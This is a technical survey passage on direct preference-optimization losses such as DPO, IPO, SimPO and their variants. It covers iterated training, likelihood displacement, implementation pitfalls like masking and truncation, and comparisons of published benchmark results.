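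One can monitor coverage by sampling from the policy during training and scoring its answers, instead of relying on the loss. Tracking the average log-probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses is also useful. If both fall, probability is moving to text that no rater compared.

### Repeated rounds

Developers often repeat the process, using the trained model to generate new pairs and sometimes to replace the reference model. Chen and colleagues model this for IPO using α, the current policy's weight in a geometric mixture with the original reference model, and λ, the fraction of new responses that come from the current policy.

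When preferences form a cycle, the policy may never converge. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and the reference model stays fixed (α = 0). With τ = 0.1, the balanced policy is unstable once λ exceeds 0.43, and the probabilities keep circling around it. If those win rates are 60% instead, the balanced policy is stable even when all the new data come from the current policy. With α = 1, any cycle makes the balanced policy unstable if any of the data come from the current policy.

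When preferences have a clear order, the policy risks losing variety. The update rule implies that in any steady state, the log-ratios against the original reference model equal the win-rate differences divided by τ(1 − α). Setting α = 0.9 therefore weakens the regularization tenfold. At α = 1, every round adds to the log-ratios until one response has all the probability. The update rule from Chen and colleagues gives the same collapse at λ = 0, without data from the current policy, because a fixed set of opponents adds the same win-rate gap in every round. The bound they prove contains λ as a factor, which wrongly suggests that the collapse requires such data.

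DPO behaves similarly. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and each round's policy becomes the next round's reference model, t rounds at β lead to the same policy as one round at β/t. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, ten rounds at β = 1 would give the third response more than 99.9% of the probability. Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model with numerical answers and describe it as convergence to the best answer. Chen and colleagues call the corresponding result entropy collapse. The outcome is good if the preferences are reliable and one best answer is enough.

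Chen and colleagues ran their update rule on preference tables built from human scores in the HelpSteer dataset, 118 of them cyclic and 4,924 strongly transitive. Larger α and larger λ/τ produced stronger oscillation in the cyclic tables and lower entropy in the others. These were numerical simulations with four responses per prompt, and no language model was trained.

Hugging Face's open-source library TRL can reproduce the case α = 1. Its *DPO Trainer* has an optional setting that moves the reference model 60% of the way to the current policy every 512 steps. Each update mixes the policy with the previous reference model, not the original one, so after five updates the original weights make up only 1% of the mixture. The logged rewards measure distance from this moving reference, so users should also track entropy and the KL divergence from the original model.

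### When the reference model favours the wrong answer

Yang and colleagues prove that the equivalence of DPO and RLHF depends on the RLHF optimum ranking every preferred response first. We can test this theorem on a case with two responses, where the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the second has a reward 1 higher than the first, and β = 1.

RLHF multiplies the odds of the second response by e, from 0.1:0.9 to 0.272:0.9, which gives it a probability of 0.232. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 73.1% of raters prefer the second response, so with unlimited data the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1, which also gives a probability of 0.232. The two methods agree exactly even though the theorem's condition fails, since the optimum still gives the worse response the higher probability.

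The proof reaches a different conclusion because it compares the RLHF optimum with a policy that favours the second response slightly more, but evaluates the loss only on comparisons that the second response won. Raising the margin from 1 to 1.2 reduces the loss on those comparisons from 0.313 to 0.263, but increases it from 1.313 to 1.463 on the 26.9% that the first response won. The average loss over all comparisons rises from 0.582 to 0.586, so the RLHF optimum is also the DPO optimum.

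If the second response wins every comparison in the data, DPO pushes that response's probability towards one, and its solution differs from RLHF's. The same happens when the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5, which meets the theorem's condition, so the difference comes from the missing wins for the first response.

The paper's argument about finite training is stronger. For the policy to favour a response that starts out less likely than the other, the log-ratio difference has to exceed the reference model's log-probability deficit, and the gradient weight shrinks as that difference grows. In the example, the deficit is 2.2, and with β = 0.1 the weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.45 by the time the two responses are equally likely. Complete responses can have much larger deficits. In the data Yang and colleagues used for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the reference model's log-probability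 differences had a standard deviation of 46.7. For a pair with a deficit that large, the weight is 0.009 when the two responses become equally likely, about 2% of its initial value.

They report that 45.5% of the pairs violate their condition at β = 0.1. This is close to a count of the pairs in which the reference model gives the preferred response a lower probability than the rejected one. The calculation used an average reward gap of only 0.02, and with that gap Bradley–Terry raters would choose the preferred response 50.5% of the time. In a later test with altered reference models, 53.2% of pairs started in the wrong order and 52.9% violated the condition.

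Logging how often the implicit reward ranks a pair correctly, and how often the policy's own probabilities do, can detect the problem during training. TRL reports the first percentage as "rewards/accuracies". Computing the second requires comparing the two responses' log-probabilities pair by pair, since batch averages can hide reversals.

### The constrained method

Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimization. (They abbreviate it CPO, like the unrelated contrastive preference optimization.) It adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for favouring the preferred response in each recorded pair:

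E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) + γ E[log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)].

Solving for the reward difference gives the usual margin minus γ(1/π*(y_w|x) + 1/π*(y_l|x)). To keep this correction fixed during training, they replace π* with the reference model, which gives the loss

−log σ(β(h_w − h_l) − γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x))).

The subtracted term works like SimPO's target margin but is larger for responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. It keeps the gradient large for longer on pairs with those responses.

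They prove that a large enough γ makes the optimal policy favour every preferred response. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their formula requires γ of at least 0.108, again assuming that the same response in a pair always wins. With unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, either response can win, and the loss subtracts the correction from whichever one does. The second response's probability then reaches only 41% at γ = 0.108, and reaching 50% requires γ = 0.146.

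The formula also produces extreme values for long responses. A 100-token response with an average log-probability of −0.5 has a probability of e^−50, so with γ = 0.25, the value used in the experiments, the formula would subtract about 10^21. The gradient weight would then be one for every pair, whatever the exact value of γ. But the reported scores vary with γ, so the implementation probably rescales the probabilities. The error bound for replacing π* with π_ref doesn't cover these runs, because at β = 0.1 it requires γ to be below 0.02.

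The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ArmoRM labels. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.47 | 14.22 | 19.2 |
| DPO | 25.09 | 24.60 | 28.9 |
| SimPO | 25.91 | 23.48 | 30.0 |
| Constrained method | 26.57 | 25.15 | 32.6 |

The constrained method leads DPO by 3.7 points on Arena-Hard, and their 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. Its interval does overlap with SimPO's, and the differences on AlpacaEval 2 are small. Meng and colleagues reported length-controlled scores about twice as high for the same model and label source, even before preference training, so the evaluations probably differed.

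The largest differences came from deliberately damaged reference models. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs. With GPT-4.1 as judge, DPO had length-controlled win rates of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and the constrained method had 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. The constrained method scored 34.0% with the undamaged reference model, but there is no matching DPO score from this judge, so it is unclear how much of the gap the damage caused. With the damaged models, more of DPO's pairs stayed in the region where the policy had improved but still favoured the wrong response. This supports the argument about fading gradients, but a smaller β would also slow the fading, so the result doesn't establish that this particular correction is necessary.

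The paper also derives a version with a hard constraint but does not test it. Apart from smoothing, its loss is the DPO loss with any reference-model log-probability difference below γ raised to γ. The closest tested method raised negative differences to zero and scored 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for the main method.

### Responses from other models

Many preference datasets contain responses from models other than the one being trained. The DPO derivation allows this in the ideal case, but when the data has incomplete coverage or the network has limited capacity, the source of the responses affects the result.

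IPO depends on the source of the responses even in the ideal case, because its objective is the win rate against the responses in the data. Suppose two good answers have rewards of 2 and 1. Against responses with a reward of 1, their win rates are 0.73 and 0.50. Against a weak model's responses with a reward of −3, their win rates are 0.993 and 0.982. The difference shrinks by a factor of 20, and so does the gap between the log-ratios. IPO is therefore poor at separating good answers when the data come from a much weaker model.

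The common remedy is supervised fine-tuning before preference training. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation explains that this step is meant to make sure the data are "in-distribution" for DPO. Comparing the reference model's average log-probability per token on the dataset with its average on its own samples shows how well the two match. A large gap means the model rarely writes text like the responses in the dataset.

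TRL can also give more weight to pairs that are more probable under the current policy. If the weight doesn't depend on which response was preferred, this doesn't change the ideal Bradley–Terry optimum, because each pair's average gradient is zero there. Outside that ideal case, weighting has the same kind of effect as changing μ.

### Sums and averages of log-probabilities

TRL's default DPO loss sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. Its "sigmoid_norm" option divides that sum by the number of unmasked tokens, which gives length-normalized DPO. The SimPO loss in PyTorch's documentation also uses the average log-probability.

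If both responses have T tokens, averaging is equivalent to summing with β/T, so values of β do not carry over between the two versions. If the lengths differ, averaging changes the objective itself, because it gives each token in the shorter response more weight.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the IPO loss using the probabilities of complete responses, but in the earlier edition, Hugging Face describes the loss as averaged over tokens. With τ = 0.1, the target difference between the two responses' log-ratios is 5. For two 200-token responses, the total log-ratios must therefore differ by 5 if the loss sums over tokens, or by 1,000 if it averages over them. Comparisons between IPO and DPO mean little unless the experimenters tuned τ for the version they used and say which version that was.

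The loss at the first training step is a quick check on the setup. If the reference model is a copy of the starting policy, which is TRL's default, all margins are zero, so the DPO loss should be log 2, or 0.693, and the IPO loss should be 1/(4τ²), which is 25 at τ = 0.1. A different value suggests a different reference model, active dropout (which TRL turns off by default) or numerical error. The check can't detect a wrong choice between sums and averages, since both give zero margins at this step.

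### Masks, end tokens, padding and truncation

Training code normally runs the prompt and response through the model together, then masks the prompt so that only response tokens count toward the loss. Omitting the mask changes the summed DPO loss only by rounding error, because the prompt has the same log-ratio in both sequences and cancels. Any opening tokens that the two responses share also cancel.

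Masking the prompt matters when a loss averages log-probabilities over tokens. In the earlier SimPO example, responses of 200 and 100 tokens had average log-probabilities of −0.5 and −0.6. Including a 100-token prompt with an average of −2 changes these to −1.0 and −1.3, which triples the difference. Masking also matters for losses that score one response at a time, such as KTO and supervised terms, because they have no second response to cancel the prompt's contribution.

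The end-of-response token belongs in the sum because it distinguishes "Canberra" as a complete answer from "Canberra" as the start of a longer one. Without it, the score for "Canberra" is the total probability of all answers that begin that way. The probabilities of different responses then count some answers more than once, so they no longer add up to one. The preference loss also doesn't teach the model when to stop.

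Padding makes the sequences in a batch equally long. It has no effect on the objective if the code masks every padding token. When a tokenizer has no padding token, Hugging Face's trainer uses the end-of-sequence token instead. Masking by position still works in this case, but masking every copy of the padding token also masks the real end-of-sequence token. Decoding a few examples and looking at the last unmasked token reveals the error.

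Packing sequences together without padding, computing the reference log-probabilities in advance, and splitting the data into different batches all leave the DPO objective unchanged, although batch composition affects the path of training. Batch composition does change the KTO objective, because KTO estimates its reference point from the batch.

Truncation changes the objective. By default, TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of the prompt and response combined. With a 900-token prompt, only the first 124 tokens of each response remain, although the preference label was based on the complete responses. In the earlier two-token example, cutting every response after its first token would give an initial "a" a probability of 0.690 instead of the optimal 0.807. If the prompt alone fills the limit, the two sequences are identical and the pair contributes no gradient.

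EasyDeL, another training library, keeps the end of the sequence by default. This preserves the responses but can break the cancellation of Z(x). With the same 900-token prompt and a limit of 1,024, there is room for 824 prompt tokens with a 200-token response, but 624 with a 400-token response. The model then scores the two responses under different prompts, whose partition functions need not be equal. Removing overlong examples avoids both problems but changes the mix of prompts, so it helps to count how many examples exceed the limit and how often the longer response was preferred.

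### A checklist for training runs

| Assumption | Usual practice | Likely effect | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters follow Bradley–Terry, so pair frequencies don't matter | One collection method, often one label per pair | Sampling can change which response ranks first | Reweight pairs, retrain and compare held-out rankings |
| Both responses come independently from one distribution (IPO) | Pair the best of several samples with the worst | Log-ratios no longer match win rates | Record how each pair was selected |
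| The data cover all relevant responses | Two responses per prompt | Probability can move to unseen text | Score new samples and track preferred log-probabilities |
| The reference model stays fixed | Refresh it between rounds | Weaker regularization and less variety | Track entropy and KL from the original model |
| Training reaches the optimum | A few passes at a low learning rate | The policy may still favour dispreferred responses | Compare reward accuracy with the policy's own ranking |
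| The data resemble the reference model's text | Reuse other models' responses | Poor coverage; for IPO, a different objective | Compare log-probabilities per token with the model's own samples |
| Log-probabilities are sums | Sum or average, depending on the loss | Different scale for β and different treatment of length | Inspect the loss code and retune β |
| Both responses are complete and share a prompt | Truncate at a fixed limit | Labels apply to fragments, or Z(x) fails to cancel | Count truncated pairs and inspect both ends |
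| Only response tokens count, including the end token | Mask the prompt and padding | Errors distort averages or remove the stopping signal | Decode the unmasked tokens |

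## Measured differences between the losses

Most of the scores so far come from papers that introduce a loss and compare it with DPO. Other researchers have tested existing losses, either by tracking probabilities during training or by tuning several losses the same way. Their results help show which assumptions matter in practice, but none of these experiments changes only the order of the assumptions.

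### Why a preferred response can lose probability

The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the dispreferred one, even if both lose probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of preferred responses. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

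Which tokens gain probability depends on how the network represents text. A language model converts the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and stores another vector for each token, its unembedding. The inner product of the two is the token's score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Training on a pair of single tokens moves the hidden embedding towards the preferred token's unembedding and away from the dispreferred token's. Any third token whose unembedding lies in that direction also gets a higher score.

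In a simplified example that is not in the paper, each vector is a single number. Suppose the unembeddings are +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", and training can change only the hidden embedding. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" increases the embedding, because the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never" is +1. This raises the score of "Yes" and lowers the scores of "No" and "Never", with "Never" falling twice as fast as "No". The table uses β = 1.

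| Increase in embedding | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.127 |

*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that covers responses of any length. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses. A small DPO step on the pair lowers the preferred response's probability if g_w · g_l > ‖g_w‖². This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and g_l has the larger norm.

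Jian and colleagues also state that every such step widens the gap between the two probabilities. Their proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction when g_w · g_l is positive, and the example contradicts their result because the gap between "No" and "Never" shrinks from 0.85 to 0.25. A small step does guarantee that the ratio between the two probabilities doesn't fall.

### Displacement in trained models

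Razin and colleagues first tested DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model to prefer one token to another and recorded the largest drop in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten prompts. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability moved harmlessly to variants such as lowercase "yes".

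A one-token answer can't be factorized further, so late factorization can't be the cause. Razin and colleagues found similar behaviour with IPO, so the Bradley–Terry model isn't necessary for it. DPO and IPO both depend only on a difference between log-ratios, and in both cases the responses share the network's parameters.

For longer responses, "Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" derives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The score is the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden embeddings, minus the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. It has the same form as the condition on gradients, with embeddings in place of gradients.

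The CHES score was tested by training three models with DPO on groups of 512 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Preferred responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher CHES scores, and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The edit distance between the two responses in a pair did not predict displacement.

The most worrying result is that DPO training intended to increase refusals of unsafe prompts reduced them. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and labelled refusals as better. More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, so the preferred and rejected answers were often nearly the same. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts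 on held-out prompts.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rates. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Because filtering changes the data but not the DPO loss, the choice of pairs can determine whether displacement is harmful. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves general instruction following, where displacement may usually be benign.

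### Restoring a normalization term

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* attributes displacement to the missing partition function. The proposed remedy, N-DPO, adds a penalty to length-normalized DPO:

λ (log((P_w + P_l)/(P_w,ref + P_l,ref)))²,

where P is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. The penalty is zero when the sum of the two means equals its value under the reference model.

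In the "No" and "Never" example, a penalty with λ = 0.1 would add 0.008 to the loss after the first unit of change and 0.179 after the second, for totals of 0.321 and 0.306. The second unit would therefore barely reduce the total loss. For long responses, however, P is not the probability of the whole response, so the penalty doesn't literally preserve the total probability of the pair.

The researchers trained three models on UltraFeedback. Each cell in the table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the change, in percentage points, in the average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. N-SimPO is SimPO with the same penalty.

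| Model | DPO | N-DPO | SimPO | N-SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.66 / −2.80 | 25.48 / −0.98 | 26.34 / −3.27 | 26.05 / −3.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.72 / −3.25 | 24.97 / +3.04 | 26.74 / +1.14 | 25.54 / +3.69 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 8.96 / −1.58 | 9.88 / +0.72 | 5.15 / −0.73 | 8.70 / −4.81 |

The standard errors of the win rates are at most 0.5 points. N-DPO did better than DPO on both measures for all three models, while the penalty had mixed effects on SimPO. (The abstract puts Llama's relative gain from N-DPO above 20%, but these scores give 15%.)

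N-DPO adds both length normalization and the penalty to DPO, and the researchers tried 45 combinations of settings for N-DPO but only nine for DPO, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. A separate test isolates it by comparing N-DPO with length-normalized DPO, and the penalty added 1.9 points for Mistral, 0.9 for Llama and 0.7 for OLMo. N-DPO scored 29.41 for Llama in this test but 24.97 in the comparison with DPO, so scores from the two tests are not interchangeable.

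The paper also shows that displacement is concentrated in a few tokens. After DPO on Mistral, about 5% of tokens had log-ratios below −2, and they accounted for about two thirds of the net fall in log-probability. With N-DPO's penalty, Llama's preferred responses kept roughly their original likelihood, but the average token log-ratio was lower after N-DPO than after DPO for both Mistral (−0.48 versus −0.30) and OLMo (−0.38 versus −0.16). It is unclear whether those averages cover only preferred responses, and N-DPO's higher learning rate may have contributed to the lower values. Still, better benchmark scores do not show that the penalty worked by preventing displacement.

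### Changing the training procedure

Jian and colleagues' stable preference optimization (SPO) combines supervised fine-tuning and DPO in one procedure. Supervised training updates the model's main weights, while preference training updates small added matrices. A further term discourages updates that could raise the dispreferred response's probability.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, in percent.

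| Model | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | Then DPO | Then SPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.3 | 44.3 | 35.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.1 | 50.5 | 49.6 | 54.4 |

On UltraFeedback prompts, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model won 50.5% of comparisons after DPO and 55.3% after SPO according to one automated judge, and 48.1% and 51.0% according to another.

These results show that one DPO configuration did badly, but they don't isolate the cause. Jian and colleagues used β = 0.5 for DPO. On GSM8K, they trained DPO with a learning rate of 3 × 10^−6 and SPO with 10^−5. SPO also continues supervised training, which probably explains much of its gain, because accuracy depended on the strength of the supervised term but barely on that of the gradient term. Adding a supervised term to DPO helped modestly on GSM8K but not consistently on UltraFeedback.

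### Ranking accuracy

Displacement concerns one response's probability. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other. Reward accuracy instead compares the two responses' implicit rewards.

In 2024, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reported that open models trained with DPO or RLHF had ranking accuracies below 60% on a range of common preference datasets. On one of them, AlpacaFarm, four such models ranked 40–42% of pairs correctly by total probability and 53–54% by average log-probability per token. Preferred responses tend to be longer, which helps explain why the total-probability accuracies are below 50%.

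The researchers compared these figures with the accuracy that perfect optimization would reach, which depends on the reference model, the raters' agreement and β. When responses were ranked by total probability, the median of this ideal accuracy over a range of β was 93–99%. The ideal is hard to reach because the policy must change so much. For example, with β = 0.1 and 99% agreement, the optimal policy shifts the log-probability difference between two responses by 46, and ordinary training stops long before that.

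They then trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, using three random seeds for each. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mostly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

A theorem explains this. If the reference model's log-probability for the preferred response is lower than for the rejected response by c, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). In the capital-city example, c = 1.39, so with β = 0.1 the loss must fall to 0.626, only slightly below its starting value of 0.693. The required loss is far lower for pairs with a large c, such as those in the Llama data of Yang and colleagues.

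Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though test loss was still decreasing. The researchers varied the weight of the reference model's term in the loss from 0 to 2, which comes close to isolating that term's effect. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when the weight was larger.

The β comparison by Liu, Liu and Cohan found the same separation. The tests of N-DPO provide newer figures, though they measure reward accuracy:

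| Loss and test data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 80.73 | 74.71 | 71.12 |
| DPO, Anthropic dialogue | 55.12 | 59.55 | 53.30 |
| SimPO, UltraFeedback | 82.12 | 76.22 | 60.19 |
| SimPO, Anthropic dialogue | 57.17 | 57.03 | 55.47 |

The DPO rows can't be compared with the 2024 results, which measured ranking accuracy. SimPO's reward is the average log-probability, so if the researchers scored SimPO with its own reward, its rows also measure length-normalized ranking accuracy. If so, newer models can rank most pairs correctly on data like their training data, but do little better than the 2024 models on other data.

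### Loss curvature and data coverage

The curvature of a loss, its second derivative, determines how precisely a low loss fixes the margin. Suppose a share p of raters prefer one response. At the minimum of the average DPO loss, the curvature with respect to the margin is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when raters are evenly split and 0.0099 when 99% agree. The same small excess over the minimum loss therefore allows an error in the margin about five times as large at 99% agreement as at an even split. With a single label per pair, the curvature approaches zero as the margin grows.

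IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so a low loss limits the margin error equally well at any level of agreement. Training time therefore has less influence on where a well-fitted margin ends up, though this doesn't make IPO's target correct.

Data coverage also affects how tightly a loss constrains the policy. A pair that makes up 1% of the data contributes a hundredth of its curvature to the average loss, so the same excess loss allows ten times the margin error it would if the pair made up all the data. Moving probability from both labelled responses to an unseen one, while preserving their ratio, doesn't change the DPO or IPO loss. Changing the shape of a loss that depends only on the margin can't remove this flat direction. Removing it requires other comparisons, an extra term such as N-DPO's penalty, or limits on what the network can do.

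### Eight losses under shared tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) compared eight losses using a common tuning procedure. Four of them (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning they depend on the difference between two responses' scores. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) are pointwise, meaning they also separately reward a high score for the preferred response or a low score for the dispreferred one. The comparison did not include KTO.

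Every method started from the same fine-tuned model. For ORPO, this meant moving the supervised term into a separate first stage and adding a β. For each method, the researchers tried at least six values of β and four learning rates, or at least 24 combinations.

On Reddit summaries, the choice of loss made little difference. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6% over 500 comparisons, and ASFT had a win rate of 87.2%. A win rate near 91% has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

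Differences appeared when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard with the reported confidence intervals.

| Loss | Type | Win rate, % | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model only | – | 2.6 | 2.1–3.2 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0 | 17.1–20.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1 | 17.5–20.6 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5 | 19.6–23.4 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9 | 18.9–22.9 |
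| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3 | 15.5–19.1 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1 | 13.6–16.7 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2 | 13.7–16.8 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5 | 11.9–15.0 |

All four pairwise losses scored higher than all four pointwise ones. If the labels "pairwise" and "pointwise" were assigned at random, this separation would occur one time in 70. It also appeared on AlpacaEval 2 and with Mistral 7B, but the 3B results on UltraFeedback were mixed. Averaging each method's three best AlpacaEval 2 scores for the 8B model still left the two groups separate, so the result didn't depend on one lucky configuration.

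Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the well-known pairwise losses differ little after tuning. The 8B results fit this conclusion, as the intervals for DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO overlap. The Mistral results fit it less well. SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO 15.9%, a gap larger than their intervals, although IPO scored higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, with 24.5% to SimPO's 23.1%. The best pairwise loss still depends on the model and the benchmark.

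The grouping is not a perfectly clean test of one assumption, because the losses also differ in other ways. Cal-DPO, for example, contains a DPO-style pairwise term. The comparison between ORPO and ASFT is cleaner. Once the researchers had moved the supervised term to the first stage, both used the same score s, the log-odds of the length-normalized probability. Their losses were

ORPO: −log σ(βs_w − βs_l)

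ASFT: −log σ(βs_w) − log σ(−βs_l).

With β = 1 and scores of 2 for the preferred response and 1 for the dispreferred one, the ORPO loss is 0.313 and the ASFT loss is 1.440. DPO and autoregressive DPO gave the same values for margins of +2 and −1, because ASFT moves a sum outside ORPO's sigmoid just as autoregressive DPO does with DPO's. Splitting by response lowered the Arena-Hard score from 20.9% to 13.5%, whereas splitting by prefix raised mathematics scores in the experiments by Oi and colleagues. Whether moving a sum outside the sigmoid helps therefore depends on which terms the loss separates.

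Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of the network's capacity to adjust the average score for each prompt. A pairwise loss is unchanged if both scores rise or fall by the same amount, which leaves more capacity for difficult comparisons. If they are right, this invariance, which permits likelihood displacement, also helps pairwise losses on these benchmarks. They supported the idea with small controlled experiments, but it remains a hypothesis about offline training.

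In an earlier test with the 8B model, ORPO scored 14.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 in its original one-stage form and 24.1% when a separate supervised stage came first. DPO scored 23.4%. Keeping the supervised term during the second stage as well lowered ORPO's score to 13.4%. SPO, by contrast, gained from continued supervised training, but on mathematics and with much smaller models.

Models trained in the first stage on 5–10% of UltraChat, a collection of about 208,000 conversations, reached at least 95% of the score they achieved with all of it.

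### Data and settings in newer comparisons

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared ways of selecting response pairs for training with DPO, IPO and SimPO. One method, which always paired responses from the same two Qwen models, worked well enough with DPO on common tasks, but performance dropped significantly with IPO and SimPO. Random selection did well with IPO and SimPO, but only on large datasets. These results show that the effect of the loss depends on the data, as the derivation predicts for IPO, so a ranking of losses from one dataset may not hold on another.

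*GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a way of weighting tokens, includes DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO among its baselines, all based on the training recipe for OLMo 3 7B. It mostly borrows their settings from earlier work, and the settings illustrate how hard it is to treat losses equally:

- SimPO did not learn at the learning rate in its official code, 10^−6, so the researchers doubled it to match DPO's.
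- KTO used half of DPO's learning rate, because higher values degrade training at β = 0.1, although Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a higher rate for KTO than for DPO.
- IPO used τ = 0.1 because DPO used β = 0.1.

In the last case, equal values do not give equal regularization. The early-training comparison in *Generalized Preference Optimization* implies that matching DPO's behaviour would require τ = 0.025.

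Even a search over only β and the learning rate takes a lot of compute. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) simulates search methods under two compute limits, equivalent to about two and sixteen full DPO runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried 24 combinations per method, which exceeds even the larger limit. A new loss can easily look better than an old one if its hyperparameters were searched more widely.

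### An experiment that would isolate the order

A direct test would start several runs from the same model and train them on the same pairs, in the same sequence, changing one derivation step. For the order of factorization and the choice model, five versions would be useful:

1. DPO with one sigmoid for each pair of responses.
2. DPO with the token-by-token sum written out inside the sigmoid. The loss is identical, so any difference from the first version measures numerical noise.
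3. Autoregressive DPO with 256 consecutive segments.
4. The same loss with tokens assigned to the 256 segments at random. This keeps the number of sigmoids but removes the link between a segment and a stretch of text.
5. DPO with β divided by values up to 256, to test whether a slower fading of the gradient is enough.

If the third version beat the fourth and fifth, the gain would have to come from comparing corresponding parts of the text. If the fifth did as well as the third, slower saturation would be the simpler explanation. Each version would need the same search over β and the learning rate, several random seeds, and a validation set separate from the final test set.

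The test set would also have to be large, because many of the reported differences between losses are only one or two points. If two models disagree on 10% of problems, comparing them problem by problem gives a standard error of about 1.4 points with 500 problems and 0.5 points with 4,000.

Testing the order of optimality and restriction requires a different design, because PPO adds its own optimization errors. Researchers could use prompts with a few dozen permitted answers and calculate every probability exactly. They could then train the same small set of parameters once with DPO and once by fitting a more flexible reward model and maximizing the KL-regularized objective over all the answers. In theory, the gap between the two results should close as the policy class grows, which researchers could test by repeating both procedures with more trainable parameters. They could also measure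 how much displacement each method causes by logging the probability of answers outside the labelled pairs.
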